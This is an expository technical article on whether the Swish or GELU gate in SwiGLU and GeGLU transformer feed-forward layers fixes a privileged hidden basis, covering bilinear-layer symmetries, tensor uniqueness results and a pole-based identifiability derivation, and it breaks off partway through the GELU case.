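# Whether the Swish or GELU gate in SwiGLU and GeGLU restores a privileged hidden basis

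## What is a privileged basis, and what do SwiGLU and GeGLU compute?

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are built from attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer takes in a vector x, a list of numbers that represents the text at one position. It expands x into a longer vector, the hidden vector, and then maps it back to the original length. Each coordinate of the hidden vector is called a hidden unit.

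Researchers who want to know what a network has learned would like to interpret its hidden units one at a time. That only makes sense if the units are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In older feed-forward layers, there is a simple reason to think they are. That reasoning is incomplete for SwiGLU and GeGLU, the newer layers used in most current models, because each of their units multiplies two quantities together.

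### Rotating a hidden vector

In a layer with two hidden units, an input might produce the hidden vector h = (3, −1). The two numbers are amounts along two directions, one per unit, and these directions form a basis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the vector unchanged but gives it new coordinates, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, or about (1.41, −2.83).

In a purely linear layer, the choice of hidden basis doesn't affect what the layer can compute. Such a layer computes h = Wx and then outputs Ph, where W and P are learned weight matrices. If R is a rotation matrix, replacing W with RW and P with PRᵀ changes the hidden units but leaves the output the same for every input, because RᵀR is the identity and so PRᵀRWx = PWx. Nothing about the function therefore distinguishes one set of hidden units from the other. The same argument works for any invertible matrix in place of R, with its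 inverse in place of Rᵀ.

An ordinary feed-forward layer also has an activation function between the two matrices. The simplest is ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. It turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), so the layer outputs 3p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the columns of P. The rotated layer applies ReLU to (1.41, −2.83) and gets (1.41, 0). Undoing the rotation gives (1, 1), so the output is p₁ + p₂, and the two layers compute different functions. Rotating the hidden vector after the ReLU and undoing the rotation in P would preserve the function, but the new coordinates would be mixtures of ReLU outputs, and the result would no longer be a layer of the same form.

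A few changes to the hidden units leave the layer's function unchanged. Reordering the units is one. With ReLU, one can also double a unit's input weights and halve its output weights, because ReLU(2g) = 2·ReLU(g). This rescaling doesn't work with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined below. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the argument. GELU(g) is g times Φ(g), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below g, so rescaling could only work if Φ(λg)/Φ(g) were the same constant for every g. The ratio is 1 at g = 0, so it would have to be 1 everywhere, which forces λ = 1. For an ordinary GELU layer, only reorderings leave the function unchanged.

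### Two meanings of "privileged basis"

The term "privileged basis" entered this debate through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an interpretability paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper calls a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. According to the paper, the residual stream, the main vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to, has no privileged basis. Layers read and write it through linear maps, so one can rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model computes. The paper lists the hidden vector of a feed-forward layer among those that do have a privileged basis.

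That definition combines a fact about the architecture with an expectation about what training will do with it. A year later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wrote that an activation function "breaks the symmetry" between directions. This makes it sensible to ask whether a single unit is interpretable, and it may encourage features to line up with single units, but it does not guarantee that they will.

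There are two properties to distinguish. A layer has a *fixed basis* if its function can be written with only one set of hidden units, up to trivial changes such as reordering. A trained network has *aligned features* if each quantity it represents lies on a single hidden unit rather than on a mixture of them. Given the weights, we can use algebra to determine whether a layer has a fixed basis. Whether features are aligned is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what we count as a feature.

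Features need not align with individual units even when the basis is privileged. Suppose a network must track three properties that rarely occur together but has only two ReLU units. It cannot give each property its own unit, so at least one property will share a unit or spread over both. The basis is still privileged, because rotating the units would change the function. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions, which is one reason units in real language models often respond to several unrelated things.

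Activations can also align with the coordinate basis where the architecture should favour no direction, as in the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached values beyond ±6 somewhere in a test batch. To check this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far from 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

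To test whether something in the architecture singled out those coordinates, the team replaced the model's normalization step with one that treats all directions alike, and the outliers stayed. They then rotated every matrix in the model, and the loss hardly changed. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one weight at a time and so treats the stored coordinates as special, but they did not consider the question settled. Whatever the cause, this is a partial alignment with coordinates that the function itself does not fix, and the paper's title still calls it a privileged basis.

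Other authors lean towards the algebraic meaning. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) object in *Weight-based Decomposition* that nonlinear activations make neurons a privileged basis, because one then cannot change to a basis of features and keep working with the layer's weights.

### The gated layer, unit by unit

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed SwiGLU and GeGLU as feed-forward layers for transformers. They descend from the gated linear unit of Dauphin and colleagues, which multiplies two linear projections of the input after passing one of them through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Shazeer swapped the sigmoid for other functions. Without bias terms, the layer computes

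output(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · σ(wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

with one term for each hidden unit i. From here on σ stands for the activation function, Swish in SwiGLU and GELU in GeGLU. A unit has three sets of weights:

- The gate row w produces the gate pre-activation g = w·x, which goes through σ. The gate rows together form the gate projection.
- The value row u produces a second number, u·x, which goes through no nonlinearity of its own. These rows form the value projection, which many codebases call the up projection.
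- The output column p is the direction in which the unit writes its result. The columns form the output projection, or down projection.

The papers use the letters W and V differently. Shazeer applies the activation to the input's projection by W, whereas *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the projection by V.

Suppose a SwiGLU unit has a gate pre-activation of 2 and a value of 3. Swish turns 2 into 1.76, so the unit adds 5.28 times p to the output. If the gate pre-activation is −2 instead, Swish gives −0.24 and the unit adds −0.72 times p, so the gate is mostly closed. Flipping the sign of the value only flips the sign of the contribution, because the layer is linear in the value. Anything that singles out particular units must therefore come from the gate or the multiplication.

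Without σ, the layer is bilinear, and each unit computes p · (w·x) · (u·x). The layer is still nonlinear in x because it multiplies two linear functions of x, but a different set of hidden units can sometimes compute the same function.

The bilinear layer also performs surprisingly well. Shazeer trained transformers that differed only in their feed-forward layers. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so the gated versions got 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072 to keep the parameter count equal. Prediction error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for the bilinear layer, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU. Roughly two thirds of the improvement over ReLU came with the multiplication alone, and shorter training runs gave about the same proportion. These results make it reasonable to ask how much the nonlinearity contributes, but they don't settle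 anything about bases, since a small improvement in loss could accompany a large change in the function.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that gating mostly makes training converge faster.

### Swish, GELU and the models that use them

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish by an automated search over candidate formulas. It comes with a parameter β:

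Swish_β(g) = g · sigmoid(βg)

SwiGLU layers as Shazeer defined them set β = 1, a case that also goes by the name SiLU. GELU is older. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, imagined multiplying each input at random by one or zero, with probability Φ(g) of keeping it, and took the average result:

GELU(g) = g · Φ(g)

At β = 0 the sigmoid equals one half, so Swish is the linear gate g/2. As β grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function and Swish approaches ReLU, which passes positive g unchanged and sets negative g to zero.

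| g | β = 0 (g/2) | Swish, β = 1 | Swish, β = 1.702 | GELU | ReLU (β → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | −0.142 | −0.018 | −0.004 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.238 | −0.064 | −0.046 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.269 | −0.154 | −0.159 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.189 | −0.150 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.350 | 0.346 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.846 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.762 | 1.936 | 1.954 | 2 |
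| 3 | 1.5 | 2.858 | 2.982 | 2.996 | 3 |

As g decreases from zero, Swish and GELU both fall below zero and then rise back towards it. Swish with β = 1 has a minimum of −0.278 near g = −1.28, and GELU has a minimum of −0.170 near g = −0.75.

The sources differ slightly on which β makes Swish closest to GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU by g · sigmoid(1.702g), which is the β = 1.702 column, while Ramachandran and colleagues compare its shape to Swish with β = 1.4. Over the range of the table, 1.702 is clearly the better fit. Matching the curvature at g = 0 gives about 1.6. For most purposes, GELU can be treated as Swish with β around 1.7.

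Since Swish_β(g) = Swish₁(βg)/β, changing β has the same effect as multiplying the gate row by β and dividing the output column by β. A model with β fixed at 1 can therefore still get the effect of a different β in each unit by learning shorter or longer gate rows. Short rows keep g near zero, where the gate is almost a straight line. When Ramachandran and colleagues let an image network learn β directly, the values did vary, from 0 to 1.5 with a peak near 1.

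*Geometric Monomial (GEM)* lists Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's models as using SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma as using GeGLU.

 The list in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which also use SwiGLU. The Gemma team's own report, *Gemma* (2024), specifies an approximated version of GeGLU, and Facebook Research lists the same kind of gate, GELU in its tanh form, for the Gemma 4 models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) sets out the formula in the Gemma-3-1B checkpoint next to that of Swish:

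Swish₁(g) = (g/2) · [1 + tanh(g/2)]

GELU(g) ≈ (g/2) · [1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (g + 0.044715g³))]

The approximation is within 0.001 of exact GELU, so the difference hardly matters here. In this form, the two gates differ only in the argument of the tanh.

### The question in exact form

Two gated layers with the same σ and n hidden units each, one with weights wᵢ, uᵢ and pᵢ and the other with weights wᵢ′, uᵢ′ and pᵢ′, can give the same output for every input x even when their weights differ. For example, the second layer might have the same units in a different order, or have one value row doubled and the matching output column halved. The first layer has a fixed basis if trivial changes like these are the only ones that preserve its output for every input.

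A yes-or-no answer to that would leave out the size of the effect. In a SwiGLU layer with β = 0.01, for example, the gate is nonlinear, so an exact rewriting that works for a bilinear layer may well fail. Yet at g = 1 the gate gives 0.5025 where a straight line gives 0.5, a difference that would be negligible in practice. We can measure the size of the effect by replacing the gate and value rows with mixtures of the old rows, picking the output columns that best compensate, and seeing how far the layer's output moves, relative to its usual size, on the inputs that a trained model actually receives.

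## How free are the hidden units when the gate has no nonlinearity?

Without σ, a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer becomes bilinear:

output(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

A gated layer with no nonlinearity in its gate is bilinear. Some bilinear layers have a fixed hidden basis and others don't, depending largely on their output columns. A fixed basis in SwiGLU therefore doesn't necessarily come from the gate's nonlinearity.

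### The layer as a block of coefficients

Take one unit with two inputs, gate row w = (1, 2) and value row u = (3, 1). It computes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

Every bilinear layer multiplies out in this way. Each output is a sum of products of two input coordinates, so a list of the coefficients describes the function completely. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, arranged the coefficients in a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers. With the output projection included, the tensor is

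T = Σᵢ pᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ uᵢ

Here ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The entry of T at position (k, a, b) is the amount that the product of input coordinates a and b adds to output k. Bias terms fit the same scheme if x includes an extra entry fixed at 1.

T contains information that does not affect the function. In the example, the matrix w uᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The 1 and the 6 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output, and replacing each with 3.5 makes the matrix symmetric without changing the function. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues use this symmetric part throughout, because the antisymmetric remainder contributes zero for every input.

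The converse also holds. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, explain that two bilinear layers compute the same function only if their tensors have the same symmetric part, S. One can read S off the function. If q(x) is one of the outputs, and eₐ is the input with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, then the corresponding entry of S is

½ [q(eₐ + e_b) − q(eₐ) − q(e_b)]

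In the example this gives ½(12 − 3 − 2) = 3.5, as it should. So whether a bilinear layer has a fixed basis depends on how many ways n units can add up to the same S.

Some of those ways are trivial. One can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's p, w and u by three numbers whose product is 1. One can also swap w and u, which leaves the unit's value unchanged because (w·x)(u·x) is the same in either order. The "gate" and "value" rows of a unit in a bilinear layer are therefore interchangeable. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows why the swap needs a linear gate. With an activation function σ, it would require σ(a)·b = σ(b)·a for all numbers a and b, so σ(a)/a would have to be constant.

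### Why rotating both projections fails

In a purely linear layer, one can rotate the hidden vector freely. In a bilinear layer, rotating the outputs of both projections by the same matrix Q generally cannot be undone in the output projection, because the layer first multiplies those outputs coordinate by coordinate, and this operation depends on the coordinates. Sharkey remarks, while discussing how to choose directions for describing the two projections, that linear transformations "do not imply any particular privileged basis", which is true of each projection on its own.

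Write a = Wx and b = Ux for the outputs of the two projections, and a⊙b for their coordinate-by-coordinate product. With two hidden units and a rotation by 45 degrees, the new units are

½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The product (Qa)⊙(Qb) contains the cross terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, which do not appear in a⊙b, so it is not equal to Q(a⊙b). For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), both original units are zero, while the new ones are ½ and −½. Any row of Q with two nonzero entries produces cross terms, so the rewriting holds for all a and b only when Q just reorders and rescales the units. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make the same point in physics terms when they list the elementwise product among the operations that "fix a gauge", which means removing the freedom to change coordinates.

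The exception is when the two new units have the same output column. The layer then adds them with equal weight, so their cross terms, which have opposite signs, cancel.

### Units that share an output column

Suppose m units all write along the same column p. Stack their gate rows into a matrix W and their value rows into a matrix U. Together they contribute

p · Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = p · xᵀWᵀUx

Only the product WᵀU matters here. For any invertible m × m matrix A, we can replace W with AW and U with A⁻ᵀU, the inverse transpose of A times U, because

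(AW)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀU) = WᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀU = WᵀU

A rotation equals its own inverse transpose, so it acts on both projections in the same way, which is why the 45-degree rotation works here. The matrix A has m² entries. Changing m of them only rescales units, which leaves m² − m dimensions of freedom, or 2 for a pair of units and 90 for a group of ten.

The simplest example is a layer that computes x₁² + x₂². One unit can square x₁ and the other x₂, but the following pair does just as well:

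x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 1), the original units have the values 9 and 1 and the rotated ones 8 and 2. For (1, 1) they have 1 and 1 against 2 and 0. Someone inspecting the first layer would find detectors for x₁ and x₂, and someone inspecting the second would find detectors for their sum and difference. Nothing in the function favours either account, and every angle other than 45 degrees gives a further pair. (With a Swish gate in each unit the equality fails, by an amount that depends on the size of the pre-activations.)

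Even the matrices A don't exhaust the possibilities, since only the symmetric part of WᵀU counts. For any number t,

x₁(x₁ + t·x₂) + x₂(x₂ − t·x₁) = x₁² + x₂²

so the value rows can tilt away from the gate rows as far as one likes.

Two units of a trained layer are unlikely to have exactly the same output column. The same freedom appears, however, whenever a researcher looks at the layer through a single output direction y. The units then all add into one number:

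y·output(x) = Σᵢ (y·pᵢ)(wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

Pearce and colleagues build their method on this. For a given y, they collect the coefficients into one symmetric matrix and compute its eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ. The output along y becomes Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ·x)², a sum over perpendicular directions that don't interact. In a bilinear classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were noticeably large. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the top horizontal stroke at different positions. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

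That consistency might suggest that the eigenvectors are the layer's true units. But it depends on the demand that the directions be perpendicular, which the researcher imposes. The function 2x₁² + x₂² has only one pair of perpendicular eigenvectors, the two coordinate axes, yet it also equals

(x₁ + x₂/√2)² + (x₁ − x₂/√2)²

whose directions are about 71 degrees apart. The paper itself warns that orthogonality may limit how interpretable the eigenvectors are.

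Combining the eigenvectors for many output directions can also recover the whole tensor, which Pearce and colleagues describe as a change of basis. The result is a much larger bilinear layer. One of their language models has vectors of length 512 and 2,048 hidden units per layer. A complete set of 512 output directions, with up to 512 eigenvectors each, gives up to 262,144 units, 128 times the original number. This is a legitimate way to analyse the function, but it doesn't show that a layer of the original size could use different units, as it could if it had no fixed basis.

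### When different output columns fix the units

A layer with four inputs can compute the two outputs x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ using one unit for each. If another two-unit layer computes the same function, its hidden values must be combinations of the two outputs, of the form c·x₁x₂ + d·x₃x₄. When c and d are both nonzero, the symmetric matrix of this expression has rank 4. A single unit multiplies two linear functions of x, so its symmetric matrix has rank at most 2. Each new unit must therefore compute a multiple of x₁x₂ or of x₃x₄ alone. Each product factors in only one way, up to scale and order, so the new layer differs from the old one only trivially, and the basis is fixed without any activation function.

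A theorem about tensors extends the argument to more units. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, quote it from earlier work. It concerns tensors that are sums of terms, each a vector times a matrix of limited rank. A bilinear layer's S has this form, with pᵢ as the vector and a symmetric matrix of rank at most 2 for each unit. Applied here, the theorem requires two things:

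- no two output columns are proportional, and
- all the gate rows and value rows, taken together, are linearly independent.

Under these conditions the units are unique up to order, scale and the swap of w and u.

Language models can't meet the second condition. A layer with n units has 2n gate and value rows, and at most d vectors of length d can be linearly independent, so n can be at most d/2. A model width of 512 therefore allows at most 256 hidden units, but the language model above has 2,048. Feed-forward layers are usually designed to expand their input, so they exceed this limit.

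Missing it doesn't mean that the units are free, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. But different output columns alone are not enough. Take a layer with outputs x₁² and x₂², again with one unit for each. Since

x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

a single unit can compute the difference of the two squares. A second layer can keep the unit for x₁², use this difference as its other unit, and obtain x₂² by subtraction. It computes the same function with a genuinely different second unit.

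This small case also shows why some well-known uniqueness results don't prove that the function determines the hidden units. Kruskal's theorem, which *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) restates, guarantees that a tensor splits into outer products in only one way, up to order and scale, if the vectors in each position are linearly independent. The layer's output columns, gate rows and value rows are each linearly independent, so T has only one decomposition. But the function determines only S, and the second layer has a different T with the same S.

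Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study networks whose units raise a single projection to a power in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. When the power is two, this is a bilinear layer with w = u. Within that class, the layer with outputs x₁² and x₂² is unique, and the alternative exists only if w and u may differ. Their general condition for squared units guarantees uniqueness for almost all choices of weights, provided the number of units is at most one less than 1.5 times the model width, or 767 at width 512. That too is below 2,048, although they note that their bound is not the best possible.

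A rough count suggests that, at realistic sizes, typical weights leave the hidden units no continuous freedom beyond rescaling. Each unit in the 512-wide model has 3 × 512 weights, two of which rescaling makes redundant, so 2,048 units have about 3.1 million free parameters. S consists of 512 symmetric matrices with 131,328 independent entries each, about 67 million in all, and a different set of units would have to match every entry. This heuristic can fail because two units with the same output column can still be varied together without changing S, however wide the model is.

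### Nearly parallel output columns

Exact uniqueness can also hide a good deal of approximate freedom. Suppose two units square x₁ and x₂, and their output columns have equal length but differ by some angle. Now replace the units with the 45-degree mixtures from the earlier example, and choose the new output columns that best compensate. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the root-mean-square error, relative to the size of the pair's output, is as follows:

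| Angle between output columns | Relative error after the rotation |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0% |
| 10° | 6% |
| 30° | 19% |
| 90° | 58% |

At 10 degrees the rotation is no longer an exact symmetry, but a 6% change in the contribution of two units out of thousands might well go unnoticed. At 90 degrees the rotated units are a poor substitute for the originals. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so most pairs of units with unrelated output columns would be near the bottom of the table.

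The claim that bilinear layers have no privileged basis is exactly true for units that write in the same direction, and for any layer studied through a single output direction. For a whole layer with many different output columns, it is at best true to a degree, and sometimes false. Multiplication alone can determine a layer's units, so a fixed basis in SwiGLU or GeGLU need not come entirely from the Swish or GELU.

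## Which changes of hidden units leave a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer unchanged?

For bilinear layers, the available uniqueness theorems cover only widths well below those that language models use. With Swish or GELU in the gate, uniqueness holds at any width for almost all weights. The only changes of hidden units that then preserve the function are reordering the units and rescaling each value row while inversely rescaling its output column. The exceptions arise either from units that share a gate row or from an identity that both Swish and GELU satisfy.

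### Ungated layers

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* studies which invertible matrices can be moved past an activation function σ in the ungated case. A matrix A is allowed if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z of pre-activations. Multiplying the input weights by A and the output weights by B⁻¹ then leaves the function unchanged. The paper calls the set of allowed matrices the intertwiner group of σ and works it out for several activations, but not for Swish or GELU. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) cover both in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) confirms that neither activation permits any rescaling.

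| Activation | Changes of hidden units that it permits |
|---|---|
| none | every invertible matrix |
| power zᵈ, d at least 2 | reorderings and nonzero rescalings |
| ReLU | reorderings and positive rescalings |
| Gaussian bump | reorderings and sign flips |
| sigmoid | reorderings |
| Swish, GELU | reorderings |

It is easy to see why a smooth activation rules out mixtures. Suppose a new unit combines two old pre-activations, with weights a₁ and a₂. We would need

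σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁σ(z₁) + b₂σ(z₂)

for all z₁ and z₂. Differentiating the right side by z₁ and then by z₂ gives zero, because each term depends on only one of them. The left side gives a₁a₂σ″(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂). Unless σ is a straight line, a₁ or a₂ must be zero, so each new unit uses a single old one. That leaves a pure rescaling, σ(az) = bσ(z). The earlier argument for GELU rules it out unless a = 1, and it works for Swish too, with the sigmoid in place of Φ.

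This group is small enough to pick out a basis. For ReLU, the paper proves that the allowed matrices are exactly those that map the set of positive coordinate axes to itself. Conversely, if all of these matrices preserve a finite set of rays, those rays must lie along the axes, so one could recover the axes from the symmetries alone.

The paper also reports a test on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. The weights of one ReLU layer were transformed, the network was frozen up to that point, and the later layers were retrained for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random allowed transformation than after a random rotation, as expected from the algebra.

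### Reordering and rescaling in a gated layer

A gated layer has two input projections, which one could try to change in different ways. Write a = Wx for the gate pre-activations and b = Ux for the values, and replace them with Aa and Bb. The change is harmless if some matrix D satisfies

σ(Aa) ⊙ (Bb) = D(σ(a) ⊙ b)

for all a and b. Look at the terms of new unit i that contain the old value bₖ. On the left they come to Bᵢₖ·σ((Aa)ᵢ), and on the right to Dᵢₖ·σ(aₖ). If Bᵢₖ isn't zero, the ungated argument applies: the new gate pre-activation (Aa)ᵢ must be aₖ itself, with no rescaling. It can't equal two different old pre-activations at once, so the new unit also draws on only one old value. That value may have any nonzero factor in front of it, because the layer is linear in the value.

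Apart from reordering, then, the only freedom is to replace a unit's weights (w, u, p) with

(w, αu, p/α), for any α ≠ 0.

Several papers from 2026 give parts of this result. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, prove that reordering the hidden units leaves the layer unchanged and point out that a general rotation does not. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, proves that rescaling by a positive α also leaves it unchanged, while *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix, which includes negative factors. Li and colleagues state the full group, which is reorderings combined with nonzero rescalings. They argue that every diagonal matrix passes through the value branch, which shows that these changes are allowed but doesn't rule out others.

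Swapping w and u leaves the layer unchanged only if the gate is linear, so the swap doesn't work for SwiGLU or GeGLU. In a SwiGLU unit with a gate pre-activation of 2 and a value of 3, it would change the unit's contribution from 5.28 to 5.72 times p.

Lengthening the gate row and shortening the value row to match also changes the layer. Breslow notes that this rescaling would work for positive factors if the gate were a ReLU, since ReLU(cg)/c = ReLU(g), but that it fails for Swish and GELU. If we double w and halve u in a SwiGLU unit, the effective gate becomes σ(2g)/2, which is 0.881 at g = 1, where the original gate is 0.731. The difference peaks at 0.21, near g = ±1.75, and fades for large |g|, where Swish is close to ReLU. Lengthening the row by any factor changes the effective gate by at most 0.278, the depth of the dip in Swish. Shortening the row is worse, because σ(cg)/c approaches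 g/2 as c shrinks, which for large positive g is half the original gate's value. The length of a gate row therefore affects the layer's function by determining how sharply the unit switches on.

By contrast, the length and sign of a value row are arbitrary on their own, because multiplying the row by any nonzero α and dividing the matching output column by α leaves the layer's output unchanged. Setting α = −1, for example, flips the sign of the unit's activations. A ranking of hidden units by activation size therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale, unless it also takes the output columns into account. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that gradients also depend on this choice, with those for the value row and the output column scaling in opposite directions.

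Training is also sensitive to this scale, so two layers that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) applied such rescalings to SwiGLU language models. In a 48-layer model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, differed by 34.78 points between ordinary training and a modified method called SAGGS+P. Each perplexity value comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

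The rescaling is also useful for merging (IA)³ fine-tuning into a model's existing weights. (IA)³ multiplies each hidden unit by a learned factor, which the output projection can always absorb. Li and colleagues find that the projection before the activation in an ordinary GELU layer can absorb only factors of 0 and 1, while the value projection in SwiGLU and GeGLU can absorb any factor.

### A derivation for SwiGLU from its poles

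So far we have let a and b take any values independently, but in a real layer both are computed from the same x. If a layer computes 2,048 gate pre-activations from 512 inputs, most combinations of pre-activations never occur, and two different sets of units might give the same output on all those that do. Something similar happened in the bilinear layer with outputs x₁² and x₂², where a different unit could compute x₁² − x₂² because it factors as (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂). To rule out such coincidences, we have to start from the layer's output as a function of x.

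The following derivation does this for SwiGLU without bias terms. Swish can be written as g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). For real g the denominator is never zero, but for complex g it vanishes wherever e⁻ᵍ = −1, which happens at g = ±iπ, ±3iπ and so on. Swish becomes infinite at these points, which are its poles. We also need the split

σ(g) = g/2 + r(g), with r(g) = (g/2)·tanh(g/2) for Swish.

The first term is a linear gate and contributes half a bilinear layer. The remainder r(g) has all the poles and is even, meaning r(−g) = r(g).

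For a typical real input x, let gᵢ = wᵢ·x be the gate pre-activation of unit i. Let the unit's coupling be Cᵢ = pᵢuᵢᵀ, the matrix that combines its value weights uᵢ and output weights pᵢ, so that Cᵢx = pᵢ(uᵢ·x). We consider the layer's output f(tx) as t ranges over the complex numbers.

1. Unit i contributes σ(tgᵢ)·t·Cᵢx, which has poles at t = ±iπ/gᵢ, ±3iπ/gᵢ and so on. The poles nearest to zero belong to the unit with the largest |gᵢ|, and their distance from zero is π/|gᵢ|. Measuring that distance gives |wᵢ·x|. Following the same pole as x varies gives the gate row wᵢ, except for its sign.
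2. Near t₀ = iπ/gᵢ, the output grows like −π²Cᵢx/gᵢ² divided by t − t₀. The strength of the pole therefore gives Cᵢx, and repeating this for different x gives the whole matrix Cᵢ.
3. Subtracting r(tgᵢ)·t·Cᵢx removes every pole of that unit, and one can do this without knowing the sign of wᵢ because r is even. The nearest remaining poles belong to the unit with the next largest |gᵢ|.
4. After the last remainder is gone, what is left is ½ Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)Cᵢx, half a bilinear layer. This part does depend on the signs of the gate rows.

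For a unit with a gate pre-activation of 2 and a value of 3, the nearest poles are at t = ±1.57i and have strength −7.40p. A unit with a gate pre-activation of −2 and the same value would have the same poles with the same strength, but at t = 1 it would contribute −0.72p to the output, while the first unit contributes 5.28p.

If no two units have equal or opposite gate rows, two layers that compute the same function must therefore have the same gate rows up to sign and the same couplings. A coupling determines u and p up to the factor α, which is the earlier rescaling. If several units share a gate row, the poles determine only the sum of their couplings, which leaves some freedom in the value projection.

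The remaining possibility is to flip the sign of wᵢ. This changes the output by −(wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)pᵢ, which is nonzero for some x unless the unit does nothing. Flipping several signs together would leave the layer unchanged only if the changes cancelled exactly. If the weights come from a continuous random distribution, this has probability zero, because a slight change to one unit would break the cancellation and there are only finitely many sets of units.

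The argument holds for any number of units, even if they have the same output column. In the bilinear layer for x₁² + x₂², one could rotate the two units freely because they have the same output column. With Swish gates, rotating them by 45 degrees changes the output at x = (1, 1) from 1.46 to 1.61.

The idea of identifying a network by its poles is much older than SwiGLU. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) uses it for ungated networks with tanh activations and credits it to Fefferman. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) uses a related argument. The sigmoid and its first two derivatives have poles of orders 1, 2 and 3, which helps show that a combination of them can vanish only if every coefficient is zero.

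Real inputs alone are also enough to separate the bilinear part from the remainder. The bilinear part gives the same output at x and −x, while the remainder changes sign. The average of f(x) and f(−x) is therefore the bilinear part, and half their difference is the remainder. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* builds on this separation. The difference does not depend on the signs of the gate rows, while the average depends on them linearly.

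### What changes for GELU

Exact GELU, g·Φ(g), has no poles, because Φ stays finite at every complex number. The conclusion survives, though, with a derivation that needs only real inputs. Divide f(tx) by t², which gives

Σᵢ gᵢ · Φ(tgᵢ) · Cᵢx

and then differentiate by t:

Σᵢ gᵢ² · φ(tgᵢ) · Cᵢx

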